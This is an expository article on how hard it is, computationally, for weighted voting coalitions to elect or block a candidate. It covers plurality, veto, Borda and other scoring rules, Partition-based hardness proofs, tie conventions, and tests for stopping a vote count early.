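# Constructive and destructive manipulation in weighted elections

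## Weighted elections, fixed votes and the two goals

In voting theory, manipulation means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. Voters can do this as a group, and in many electorates their votes have unequal weight, as when shareholders own different amounts of stock or states have different numbers of electors. Suppose such a group knows how everybody else has voted and has not yet filled in its own ballots. In *constructive manipulation*, the group wants a particular candidate to win. In *destructive manipulation*, it only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. In both cases it has to work out which ballots, if any, would achieve its goal. Some voting rules allow a quick calculation, but for others no known method is fast on every input. For several well-known rules, the difficulty depends on which of the two goals the group has.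 The subject belongs to computational social choice, which studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science.

### Ballots, rules and weights

A ballot here ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. For example, the ballot p > a > b puts p first and b last. There are m! possible rankings of m candidates (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m), so three candidates allow six rankings and four allow 24. A voting rule is a function that takes all the ballots and returns a winner. Plurality, the most familiar rule, counts only first places. Rules with several rounds also fit this definition, because voters submit full rankings at the start and cannot revise them between rounds.

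A *weight* is a positive whole number w attached to a voter, whose ballot then counts as w identical ballots. A voter of weight 5 therefore cannot give three ballots to one candidate and two to another, as five separate voters could. Fractional weights add nothing new, since multiplying them all by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers.

Companies are the most common weighted electorates. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each stockholder has one vote per share unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The US Electoral College is nearly a weighted electorate too. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* lists 538 votes for the 2024 and 2028 elections, with 270 needed to win and allocations from 3 for the smallest states to 54 for California. All states but Maine and Nebraska give their whole allocation to the statewide winner,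 so Procaccia (2021), in *The Electoral College*, models the institution as 51 weighted voters (the states and the District of Columbia), ignoring those two exceptions and assuming that every state's electors vote as a bloc.

Some county boards in New York State also vote by weight. Their members are the supervisors of towns with very different populations. In 1968 the US Supreme Court applied its one-person-one-vote standard to local governments, and some counties complied by keeping their boards and weighting the votes, according to the New York State Association of Counties' *The Right Size for County Legislatures*. The Warren County Board of Supervisors' *2026 Weighted Vote* (2026) lists twenty seats with a total of 1,002 votes, of which 502 are a majority. The supervisor for Hague has 10 votes, and each of the five supervisors for Queensbury has 89.

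### From manipulability to computational difficulty

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that every voting rule that always names a single winner, and under which at least three candidates are able to win, can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one voter's ballot decides the result whatever the others do. Under any other such rule, there are situations in which some voter does better by misreporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that such ballots exist, but does not establish how much work it takes to find one. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued that a manipulable rule might still be safe in practice if finding the right ballot takes too long, even for a voter who already has perfect information about all the others.

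Most of the rules they tried gave no such protection against a single manipulator. Their greedy procedure puts the favoured candidate c at the top of the ballot, fills each next place with any candidate who can stand there without preventing c from winning, and gives up if nobody fits. They proved that it quickly finds a winning ballot whenever one exists for plurality and three other standard rules (Borda, maximin and Copeland, defined in later sections). They did find one rule that gives protection. It ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win minus the number they lose, and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten, much as chess federations do. Under this rule, placing c at the top can also improve a rival's tie-break, and deciding whether a winning ballot exists becomes NP-complete, a form of hardness explained below.

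This result holds only if the number of candidates can grow without limit. Most real elections have few candidates, and a single voter who faces three can try all six possible ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm addressed this objection in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002) by keeping the number of candidates small, replacing the single manipulator with a coalition, and giving the voters weights. They also defined the constructive and destructive problems in the form that later work has used. They had software agents in mind as voters, since an expert can write a strategic voting algorithm once and any number of agents can run it.

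A year later Jérôme Lang joined Conitzer and Sandholm for a follow-up, *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, which determined how many candidates it takes for each rule to become hard to manipulate. Depending on the rule, the number was three, four or seven, or manipulation stayed easy with any number of candidates. The paper also added veto and plurality with runoff to the original list of rules. In 2007 the three merged and expanded both conference papers into a journal article, and its definitions are the standard ones.

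### The two decision problems

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, state the problems for a fixed voting rule as follows.

- *Constructive coalitional weighted manipulation.* Given: a set S of weighted votes, the weights of a set T of votes that are still open, and a preferred candidate p. Question: can the coalition cast the votes in T so that p wins?
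- *Destructive coalitional weighted manipulation.* Given: S and the weights of T as before, and a disliked candidate h. Question: can the coalition cast the votes in T so that h does not win?

S contains the *fixed votes*, the ballots of everybody outside the coalition, complete with rankings and weights. T is the *coalition*. Its weights are part of the input and its rankings are what the coalition has to choose. For a rule with a random element, such as a knockout tournament with a random draw, the input also includes a probability r, and the question becomes whether p can win with probability greater than r, or h with probability less than r. (What counts as winning when candidates tie is a matter of convention, and the next section deals with it.)

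These definitions do not include the coalition members' true preferences. An economist would more naturally ask whether the coalition can get a result it likes better than the result of honest voting. Conitzer and his co-authors defend the simpler goals as special cases of that question. If every member gains 1 when p wins and nothing otherwise, the coalition's only sensible aim is to make p win. Stopping h is likewise the only sensible aim if every member gains 1 from any result except a victory for h. So if either special case is hard, the general question is hard too.

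The destructive problem has a second use, which involves no bad faith. Suppose officials have counted some of the ballots, h is ahead, and they want to know whether they can stop counting. They can stop exactly when no way of filling in the remaining ballots would keep h from winning. Checking this means solving the destructive problem with the uncounted ballots as T.

### Polynomial time, NP-completeness and Partition

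Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P, or solvable in *polynomial time*, if some method solves every instance in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in that length, such as its square or its cube. A method whose number of steps doubles with each additional voter is exponential and soon becomes useless, because with 100 voters it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

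NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Both manipulation problems are in NP for every rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time. The proof is the coalition's set of ballots, which one checks by adding them to the fixed votes and running the rule. This leaves open whether such ballots can also be found in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

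To prove a new problem NP-complete, one shows how to translate every instance of a known NP-complete problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. This translation is called a *reduction*. In this subject the known problem is nearly always *Partition*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with total 2K has a subset that sums to K. Warren County's twenty weights are a real instance, with 2K = 1,002. There are more than a million possible subsets, so it is not obvious whether one of them sums to 501, but checking a proposed subset takes only a few seconds. Four Queensbury supervisors, three from Glens Falls and the one from Hague have 4 × 89 + 3 × 45 + 10 = 501 votes between them, exactly half the total and one short of a majority.

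Reductions from Partition to manipulation share a basic design. They turn each number in the Partition instance into the weight of one coalition member, usually after multiplying it by a constant, and set the fixed votes so that the coalition reaches its goal only if it splits its weight exactly in half between two kinds of ballot. A fast method for the manipulation problem could then be used to solve Partition.

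All the examples that follow use two small coalitions. The first has members of weights 1, 2 and 3, and can be split into equal halves because 1 + 2 = 3. The second has members of weights 1, 1 and 4, and cannot be split equally because the member of weight 4 outweighs the other two combined. Both have three members and a total weight of 6, so any difference in what they can do must come from how the weight is distributed. Some examples multiply the weights by a constant, for instance to 2, 4, 6 and 2, 2, 8, without changing their proportions.

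All hardness of this kind depends on P and NP being different. If they are equal, every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution and the protection disappears. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), describes this as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, concerned with building polynomials out of additions and multiplications. P versus NP remains open, and an Oxford researcher cited by 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, expects that settling it will take new mathematical methods.

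### Why unequal weights make the difference

If all the manipulators have the same weight and the number of candidates is fixed, both problems are in P for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The argument is a count. With equal weights it makes no difference which member casts which ballot; only the number of members who choose each ranking matters. There are m! rankings, and between 0 and n of the n manipulators choose each of them, so there are at most

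(n + 1)<sup>m!</sup>

different joint ballots. Since m is fixed, the exponent is a constant and the bound is a polynomial in n. The coalition can go through all the possibilities and run the rule on each one. (The stored copy of the 2007 article prints the bound as "(n + 1)m!", with the exponent dropped to the line. The proof's own wording, 0 to n voters for each of the m! orderings, shows that m! belongs in the exponent.)

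For twenty manipulators and three candidates, the bound is 21<sup>6</sup>, about 86 million. The exact number of combinations is only 53,130, because the numbers for the six rankings must add up to twenty. With four candidates, the exact number is already about 960 billion. The search time grows polynomially with the size of the coalition, but an exponent of 24 still makes the search impractical.

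The count no longer holds when weights are unequal, because it then matters who casts which ballot. Twenty members with different weights can assign themselves to six rankings in 6<sup>20</sup> ways, more than three quadrillion, and each additional member multiplies the number by six. Weights matter even with three members and two rankings. A coalition with weights 2, 2 and 2 can give the first ranking a total weight of 0, 2, 4 or 6. Weights 1, 2 and 3 can give it any whole number from 0 to 6. Weights 1, 1 and 4 can give it any of those totals except 3, which is the even split that a reduction from Partition requires.

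A large number of assignments does not prove hardness, because many assignments may lead to the same totals. How much this helps depends on the size of the weights. When they are small, Partition is easy in practice, because one can go through the numbers one at a time and keep a list of the totals reachable so far. For Warren County that list never has more than 1,003 entries, from 0 to 1,002. But weights are normally written in binary, so that a weight of one million takes twenty digits rather than a million tally marks. The length of the list grows with the weights themselves, while the length of the input grows only with their number of digits. For weights of 100 binary digits, the list could have more than 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Partition is NP-complete when its numbers are written in binary, and in P when they are written in tally marks.

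The early proofs contain an error on this point. In the 2002 proof for the Borda rule, the fixed votes consist of 6K − 1 voters with one ranking and another 6K − 1 with a second ranking, each of weight 1. If K has 100 binary digits, nobody could write out that list of voters in polynomial time, so the translation is not a valid reduction. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, judged several of the 2002 and 2003 proofs "technically incorrect" for this reason. They fixed the error by replacing each group of 6K − 1 voters of weight 1 with one voter of weight 6K − 1. The outcome of the election is the same, and the weight has only a few more digits than K. None of the papers' results changed. The 2007 article still uses the old wording, so readers should take "4K voters" with some ranking to mean a single voter of weight 4K.

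Weighted manipulation is easy to decide when there are only two candidates. Every reasonable rule then compares the total weight behind each candidate, so a coalition that wants p to win, or equivalently wants h to lose, can do no better than to rank p first on every ballot. Both problems can therefore be solved by adding the coalition's weight to p's fixed weight and comparing the total with h's. If the fixed votes give h a weight of 10 and p a weight of 5, either test coalition raises p to 11 and p wins. If they give p only 3, p reaches at most 9 and loses however the coalition votes.

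## How the two problems are related

If a voting rule always names exactly one winner, a method for the constructive problem also solves the destructive one. In an election with m candidates, this takes at most m − 1 runs of the method, one for each candidate other than the one the manipulators want to defeat. The manipulators can succeed exactly when they can make at least one of those other candidates win.

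1. Whatever the ballots, h loses exactly when one of the other m − 1 candidates wins.
2. The coalition can therefore stop h exactly when some rival x, and some choice of ballots for T, make x the winner.
3. For any particular x, asking whether such ballots exist is the constructive problem with x in the place of p.
4. So it is enough to ask the constructive question once for each rival. If one answer is yes, the ballots that elect that rival also stop h. If every answer is no, h wins however the coalition votes.

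Conitzer and Sandholm stated this argument in one sentence in 2002 and gave the increase in computation as a factor of m. However, m − 1 calls are enough, because the question doesn't need to be asked about h.

In a plurality election where the fixed votes give 10 to h, 5 to a and 3 to b, a coalition with total weight 6 can raise a to 11 or b to 9. Constructive manipulation therefore succeeds for a but not for b, and its success for a means the coalition can stop h from winning. If h had 12, constructive manipulation would fail for both a and b, and h would still win.

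A polynomial-time method for the constructive problem therefore yields one for the destructive problem, even if the number of candidates is unlimited. Conitzer and colleagues settled the destructive problem for plurality and for knockout cups with a known draw in this way. It also follows that if the destructive problem is NP-complete for some rule, the constructive problem cannot be in P unless P = NP. This does not show that the constructive problem is NP-complete in the usual sense, because that requires translating each destructive instance into a single constructive one. The argument here uses m − 1 constructive instances and answers "yes" if the answer to any of them is "yes".

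The argument does not cover rules with a random element. Suppose the coalition wants to push h's chance of winning below 1/2. It succeeds if the chances are 0.4 for h and 0.3 each for a and b, but fails if they are 0.6 for h, 0.4 for a and 0 for b. The strongest rival has a better chance in the second case than in the first, so checking whether some rival's chance reaches a fixed threshold cannot show whether the coalition succeeded.

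### Why the converse fails

A coalition that can stop h from winning may still be unable to make p win. If the fixed votes give h a weight of 10, a 5 and p 3, a coalition of weight 6 can stop h by voting for a, which raises a to 11, but it can raise p only to 9.

Being able to stop each rival of p separately does not mean the coalition can make p win. For p to win, all the rivals have to lose at once, and stopping each one may take different ballots. Suppose the fixed weights are 10 for a, 10 for b and 0 for p, and the coalition has weight 6. The coalition can stop a by voting for b, or stop b by voting for a, but p cannot get more than 6.

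With two candidates, the constructive and destructive problems are equivalent, since stopping one candidate means electing the other. With three candidates under the Borda rule, the constructive problem is NP-complete, while the destructive problem is in P because of a short test that works for most score-based rules. So unless P = NP, no series of destructive questions can solve the constructive problem in polynomial time.

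### What ties do to the argument

Many voting rules allow ties for first place, and the literature has two conventions for handling them. In the *unique-winner model*, a candidate wins only by finishing first alone. In the *nonunique-winner model*, also called the co-winner model, candidates who tie for first all win. The choice of model affects the two goals in opposite ways. A coalition that wants to elect p can settle for a tie for first between p and another candidate only in the nonunique-winner model, while a coalition that wants to stop h can settle for a tie between h and another candidate only in the unique-winner model.

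Two plurality results show that the first step of the argument can fail. If a and b have 5 points each and h has 4, h is not a winner, but neither a nor b is the only winner. If a and h have 5 points each, a is a winner, but so is h. These results rule out three of the four ways to pair a destructive goal with a constructive question about the rivals.

| What the coalition wants for h | What it asks about each rival | Equivalent? |
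|---|---|---|
| h is not a winner | Can the rival be a winner? | No: a 5, h 5 |
| h is not a winner | Can the rival be the only winner? | No: a 5, b 5, h 4 |
| h is not the only winner | Can the rival be the only winner? | No: a 5, b 5, h 4 |
| h is not the only winner | Can the rival be a winner? | Yes |

The last pairing works because there is always at least one winner, so h is not the only winner exactly when some other candidate is among the winners. A fast constructive method for the nonunique-winner model therefore gives a fast destructive method for the unique-winner model.

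Using the same winner model for both problems can produce wrong answers even for plurality. Suppose the fixed weights are 11 for h, 5 for a and 3 for b, and the coalition has weight 6, so it can tie a with h but not put a ahead. In the nonunique-winner model, a can become a winner, so the four-step argument would imply that the coalition can stop h from winning. It cannot, because h has 11 and no rival can get more. In the unique-winner model, no rival can become the only winner, so the argument would imply that the coalition cannot stop h. But it can, because a tie at 11 keeps h from being the only winner.

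Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, warn experts against this mistake. They point out that when candidates can share a victory, it is false that a candidate loses exactly when another can win. The fast constructive method already known for Schulze's rule in the nonunique-winner model therefore can't be carried over to the destructive problem on that basis. They add that a similar statement is true if only a sole winner counts, but it involves the change of model shown in the last row of the table.

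*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives the valid pairing in its study of control, a related attack in which the chair of an election changes who stands or who votes. It adds the condition that the rule must always produce a winner. Condorcet voting does not meet this condition, because it elects a candidate only if that candidate beats every other one head to head. Suppose the fixed votes are h > a > b with weight 8, a > b > h with weight 2 and b > h > a with weight 2. Then h beats a by 8 and b by 4, and a beats b by 8, so h wins. If the coalition votes b > h > a with its whole weight of 6, b beats h by 2, h still beats a, and a still beats b by 2, so nobody wins. The coalition has stopped h, but it could not have elected a or b with any ballots, because a always loses to h and b always loses to a.

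In the same study, a chair can sometimes achieve the constructive goal of making a favourite the Condorcet winner by removing candidates, and can quickly work out how. The destructive goal is impossible, because a current Condorcet winner beats every rival and still does after some are removed. This apparent exception is consistent with the m − 1 argument, which compares how hard it is to find out whether an attack exists, and that is very easy when the attack can never work.

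Conitzer and colleagues counted a tie as a failure for the coalition in both problems, so they did not use either model throughout. Under their convention, p must be the only winner and h must not be a winner at all. They justified this by imagining that a lottery breaks ties. Even a two-way tie would give p a probability of only 1/2, below a required 2/3, and even an m-way tie would give h a probability of 1/m, above a limit of 1/(m + 1). Their convention corresponds to the second row of the table, so the one-sentence argument has a gap. If a and b each score 5 and h scores 4, the coalition has stopped h, but no candidate is the only winner.

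The gap does not matter for plurality, because a coalition that can keep h from winning can do so by giving all its weight to the rival with the most fixed weight, who then becomes the only winner. The gap also disappears for any rule with a tie-break fixed in advance, because exactly one candidate then wins and the two models coincide. Hemaspaandra and colleagues still prefer the nonunique-winner model for general use, arguing that tie-breaks are often arbitrary and can change the character of a rule.

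The choice of model can decide whether a problem is easy. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) cites the constructive problem for Copeland's rule with three candidates, which is in P in the unique-winner model and NP-hard in the nonunique-winner model. Even plurality is affected once people vote in sequence. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, consider a manipulator who knows the ballots already cast but not the later ones, and who wants a guarantee against whatever the remaining outsiders do. With weighted plurality votes, this problem is in P in the nonunique-winner model. In the unique-winner model the destructive version is NP-hard, and the constructive version is coNP-hard. (The class coNP is the mirror image of NP: there it is the "no" answers that have quickly checkable proofs.)

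### Why these two goals

Real coalitions may value every candidate differently. Conitzer and colleagues chose constructive manipulation (one candidate is worth 1 and the rest 0) and destructive manipulation (one is worth 0 and the rest 1) as the extreme cases of such preferences. Because any definition of manipulation based on utilities includes both cases, hardness for either one carries over to that definition.

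If the constructive problem is easy, many more general goals are also easy. A coalition that wants to elect somebody from a given set of candidates can test each member of the set in turn, with at most m calls to an algorithm for the constructive problem. Stopping h is one such goal, where the set contains everyone except h. The choice of set depends on what counts as a successful manipulation. For example, take plurality with fixed weights of 10 for h, 7 for b, 5 for a and 2 for c, and suppose the members of the 1-2-3 coalition value the candidates as follows.

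| Candidate | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum | Can the coalition elect this candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| a | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 | Yes, with 11 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Yes, with 13 |
| c | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | No, at most 8 |

If everyone votes honestly, the member of weight 1 votes for a, the other two vote for c, and h wins. If a manipulation counts as successful only when every member prefers the new winner to h, the set of acceptable winners is b and c, and the coalition can elect b. If it only has to raise the sum of the members' utilities, a joins the set. This second definition makes sense if the members can pay each other, because the member of weight 1 gains 9 from a's victory and can easily compensate the other two, who each lose 1. Conitzer and Walsh make the same point in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* for a single manipulator, who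 can find the best electable candidate by testing each one.

A fast destructive method is much less useful for general goals. It suits a coalition that is indifferent among all candidates but one, and in this example it would show only that the coalition can stop h from winning.

Testing candidates one at a time also depends on knowing all the other votes. Suppose a and b have 10 each and h has 5. The coalition votes next, with weight 6, and an outsider with weight 7 votes last. If the coalition votes for a, the outsider can still elect b by 17 to 16, but can bring h only to 12. If the coalition votes for b, the outsider can elect a by the same margin. The coalition can therefore guarantee that a or b wins, but not which one. For this reason Hemaspaandra and colleagues define the goal in sequential elections as a win for a given candidate "or better", and the candidate who meets that goal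 may vary with the later votes.

### When a count can stop

Election officials can also use the destructive problem to decide whether to stop collecting votes while h is ahead. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Vote Elicitation* calls this question "elicitation-not-done". A "yes" means that h could still lose once the remaining votes are cast, so the officials have to continue. Stopping early can help because voters may find it hard to work out their preferences, collecting votes takes effort, and people may prefer to keep their rankings private.

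If the open ballots have weights 1, 2 and 3, they can add at most 6 to a candidate's plurality total. With current totals of 12 for h, 5 for a and 3 for b, h is certain to win because a can reach only 11. If h has 10 instead, a can overtake h. If h has 11, a can tie, so h is certain to be a winner but not certain to be the only one, and whether that counts as a guaranteed win depends on the tie convention.

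Conitzer and Sandholm found the test easy for plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and approval voting. The exception was single transferable vote, for which the question is NP-complete even with one ballot missing, when the number of candidates is not fixed.

Walsh (2008) observes in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* that this creates a tension for anyone choosing a voting rule, because manipulation should be hard but the stopping test should be easy. By the m − 1 argument, any rule with an easy constructive problem also has an easy stopping test. The reverse does not hold, so a rule can have an easy stopping test even when constructive manipulation is hard. One such rule pairs the candidates off in a single knockout round and then applies plurality to the survivors. Constructive manipulation is NP-hard for this hybrid when the number of candidates is unlimited, but Walsh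 gives a polynomial-time stopping test that works even with weighted votes.

So far each ballot has been either complete or entirely missing. Officials might instead ask voters about one pair of candidates at a time, which leaves partly known ballots. Walsh proved that this can make the stopping test harder. The proof uses a knockout cup in which a meets b, the winner meets c, and the winner of that match meets d. The partly known ballots, whose weights come from a Partition instance, all rank a above c, which guarantees that a would beat c. So c can win the cup only if b first eliminates a and then loses to c. The other votes are set so that each of these two results needs at least half the weight of the partly known ballots. No single ballot can contribute to both, since a ballot with c above b and b above a would have c above a. So c can win only if the weights split into equal halves.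 If they cannot, d is certain to win and the officials can stop.

With four or more candidates, deciding whether to stop is coNP-complete when ballots can be partly known, but in P when each ballot is either fully known or entirely unknown. With three candidates, both versions are in P. The total weight in the proof is odd, so no match can end in a tie and the result does not depend on how ties are handled.

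Walsh also gives a three-candidate example for Copeland's rule, in which a candidate's score is the number of head-to-head wins minus the number of losses. The example concerns the constructive goal of making p win by changing single preferences, not the stopping test. The fixed ballots are p > a > b and p > b > a, with weight 3 each. Three further ballots, with weights 1, 2 and 3, rank both a and b above p, and the manipulators can change only the order of a and b. Then p ties 6–6 with each rival. If a and b also tie, all three candidates score 0 and p ties for the win. Otherwise the winner between a and b scores 1 and wins alone. The manipulators therefore need to split their weights equally, which is possible with weights 1, 2 and 3 but not with 1, 1 and 4. The need for an equal split makes the problem NP-complete.

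Walsh draws a contrast with manipulators who control whole ballots, whose problem is in P for three candidates. But that result holds in the unique-winner model, while the example counts a three-way tie as a victory for p. In the nonunique-winner model, the problem is not easy even with control over whole ballots. If the fixed ballots are a > b > p and b > a > p, with weight 3 each, a coalition of total weight 6 must put p first on every ballot to tie with both rivals, and must split its weight equally between a and b in second place. The Copeland example thus mixes two tie conventions, and the cup is better evidence that missing single preferences make a difference.

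There is also a Copeland example for the stopping test, though it needs an unlimited number of candidates. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, call h a *necessary winner* if h wins under every completion of the partly known rankings. For Copeland with unweighted votes, deciding whether h is a necessary winner is coNP-complete, even if each ballot leaves only a constant number of candidate pairs unordered. Walsh had listed this case as polynomial, citing Conitzer and Sandholm, but their definition covers only ballots that are missing entirely.

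Some rules are no harder to check when ballots are only partly known. Xia and Conitzer found polynomial-time tests for maximin and for positional scoring rules such as Borda. For plurality with runoff, the complexity again depends on how ties are treated. The test is in P if h must be the only winner, but coNP-complete if h only has to be among the winners.

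## Plurality, veto, Borda and other positional scoring rules

Many voting rules award points for each place on the ballot. A *positional scoring rule* for m candidates is defined by a *scoring vector*, a list of whole numbers

α = (α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>, …, α<sub>m</sub>), where α<sub>1</sub> ≥ α<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ α<sub>m</sub>.

A ballot of weight w gives wα<sub>1</sub> points to the candidate in first place, wα<sub>2</sub> to the candidate in second place, and so on. The candidate with the most points wins. The best-known rules of this kind have these vectors:

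| Rule | Scoring vector | With four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, …, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Veto | (1, …, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Borda | (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| k-approval | k ones, then zeros | (1, 1, 0, 0) for k = 2 |

Under veto, the candidate with the lowest total weight of last-place votes wins. Plurality is 1-approval, and veto is (m − 1)-approval.

These rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots. Suppose the votes are a > b > c with weight 4, c > b > a with weight 3 and b > c > a with weight 2. Plurality elects a, who has 4 first places to 3 for c and 2 for b. Veto elects b, who is never ranked last. Borda also elects b, with 11 points to 8 each for a and c.

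Two different vectors can define the same rule. Adding a constant to every entry gives every candidate the same number of extra points, and multiplying every entry by a positive number only changes the scale. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2018) notes that two vectors define the same rule exactly when these two operations can turn one into the other. For example, (3, 1, 1) is plurality, since subtracting 1 from each entry and then halving gives (1, 0, 0). One can therefore assume that the last entry is 0.

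### Why plurality is easy

A plurality ballot gives all its weight to the candidate ranked first. A coalition that wants p to win should therefore put p first on every ballot, and if p still doesn't win, no other set of ballots will work. To stop h from winning, the coalition should put the rival with the most fixed weight first on every ballot. Both problems are in P for any number of candidates, and how the coalition's total weight is divided among its members makes no difference.

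Under every other rule in the table, a ballot also distinguishes among the candidates below first place. The members of a coalition that wants p to win must therefore also decide how to rank the other candidates, and this decision makes the problem difficult.

### Veto with three candidates

Suppose the only fixed vote is a ballot of weight 5 that ranks p last, and the coalition has weights 2, 4 and 6. Each member should rank either a or b last. For p to win, a and b must each be ranked last by voters with a total weight of more than 5. The members of weight 2 and 4 can rank a last while the member of weight 6 ranks b last, which puts a weight of 6 against each, so p wins. With weights 2, 2 and 8, the total is the same, but the most even split is 8 and 4, and the candidate with only 4 against it beats p.

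Conitzer and Walsh use this construction to prove that constructive manipulation of veto is NP-complete with three candidates. Given a Partition instance with numbers k<sub>i</sub> and total 2K, they set up one fixed ballot of weight 2K − 1 that vetoes p, and a coalition with weights 2k<sub>i</sub>. For p to win or tie, a and b must each receive vetoes of total weight at least 2K − 1, and therefore at least 2K, because the coalition's weights are all even. The coalition's total weight is 4K, so it must split its vetoes equally between a and b. Neither rival can tie with p, because the veto weight against p is odd and the weight against each rival is even, so the proof works in both winner models.

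### Borda with three candidates

Conitzer and Sandholm gave the corresponding proof for Borda. A coalition that wants p to win can again put p first on every ballot, since moving p up gives p more points and never gives more to anyone else. Each member then decides only whether to rank a or b second, which gives that candidate one point per unit of the member's weight.

The reduction again starts from numbers k<sub>i</sub> with total 2K. The fixed votes are a > b > p and b > a > p, each with weight 6K − 1. The coalition has one member of weight 6k<sub>i</sub> for each number k<sub>i</sub>.

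1. The fixed votes give a and b 2(6K − 1) + (6K − 1) = 18K − 3 points each, and p none.
2. The coalition's total weight is 12K, so p gets 24K points from its first places.
3. To stay behind p, a and b can each gain at most 6K + 2 points from second places. If a tie with p is acceptable, the limit is 6K + 3.
4. All the coalition's weights are multiples of 6, and the next multiple of 6 after 6K is 6K + 6. So in either case a and b can each gain at most 6K.
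5. Together they gain exactly 12K, because every coalition ballot puts one of them second. Each must therefore gain exactly 6K, and the numbers k<sub>i</sub> behind each half sum to K.

Conversely, if some of the numbers sum to K, the members with those weights can rank candidate a second while the others rank candidate b second. Then a and b each finish with 24K − 3 points, and p wins alone with 24K.

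With K = 3, the two fixed ballots have weight 17 each and together give a and b 51 points each. Each test coalition has a total weight of 36 after its weights are multiplied by 6, and gives p 72 points.

| Coalition | Most even division of second places | a | b | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 18 | 18 and 18 | 69 | 69 | 72 | p wins |
| 6, 6, 24 | 24 and 12 | 75 | 63 | 72 | p loses |

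The second coalition always leaves a or b with at least 75 points, because its member of weight 24 has to rank one of them second.

The factor of 6 deals with ties. Half-sized weights, 3K − 1 for each fixed ballot and 3k<sub>i</sub> for the coalition, would work in the unique-winner model but not in the nonunique-winner model. With K = 3, a and b would start with 24 points each. A coalition with weights 3, 3 and 12 would give p 36 points and could leave a with 24 + 12 = 36 and b with 30. Then p would tie for first place even though the coalition cannot split its weight equally.

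### How exact the division has to be

With three candidates, the whole constructive problem can be stated as a question about a range of numbers. Take a vector (α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>, 0), and write F(a), F(b) and F(p) for the candidates' scores from the fixed votes and W for the coalition's total weight. If members with total weight x put a second, p is the only winner exactly when

F(a) + α<sub>2</sub>x < F(p) + α<sub>1</sub>W and F(b) + α<sub>2</sub>(W − x) < F(p) + α<sub>1</sub>W.

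The first condition sets an upper limit on x and the second sets a lower limit. The coalition succeeds if some of its members have a combined weight within these limits. In the Borda example, x must be between 16 and 20. The coalition with weights 6, 12 and 18 can reach 18, while the one with weights 6, 6 and 24 can reach only 0, 6, 12, 24, 30 and 36.

Small changes to the fixed votes can make the problem much easier. If each fixed ballot has weight 15 instead of 17, a and b start with 45 points each, and x can be anywhere from 10 to 26. The coalition with weights 6, 6 and 24 can now elect p by 72 points to 69 and 57. No search is needed if the range is wider than the weight of the heaviest member and the coalition's possible totals extend to both sides of it. Switching members from b to a one at a time must then produce a total inside the range, because no single switch can jump over it.

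Hard cases therefore occur only in a narrow range. In *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) say these cases require a very specific partition of the coalition, and expect them to be rare under any reasonable distribution of votes. The later section on how much protection the hardness results give discusses this argument, along with experiments on veto and approximation algorithms.

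### Which scoring vectors are hard

The Borda proof extends to every three-candidate scoring vector that is not equivalent to plurality and does not make all candidates tie. Conitzer and colleagues, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, and Procaccia and Rosenschein discovered this independently. For a vector (α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>, 0), scaled if necessary so that α<sub>2</sub> is at least 2, the two fixed ballots have weight (2α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>2</sub>)K − 1 each, and the coalition's weights are (α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>)k<sub>i</sub>. Doubling the Borda vector (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives the weights 6K − 1 and 6k<sub>i</sub> used in the proof above.

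Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved the general result for any fixed number of candidates:

- If α<sub>2</sub> = α<sub>3</sub> = … = α<sub>m</sub>, constructive manipulation is in P.
- For every other scoring vector, it is NP-complete.

This *dichotomy* theorem puts every rule in the family into one of two classes, and it holds in both winner models. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call the property that makes a rule hard "diversity of dislike", meaning that the candidates below first place do not all get the same number of points.

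Only two kinds of rule are easy. If all the entries are equal, every election is a complete tie. If the first entry is larger and the rest are equal, the rule is equivalent to plurality. Any other vector is hard, even if it is close to plurality. With three candidates, for example, (1000, 0, 0) is easy but (1000, 1, 0) is NP-complete. Veto and Borda are hard with three or more candidates, and k-approval is hard when 2 ≤ k < m.

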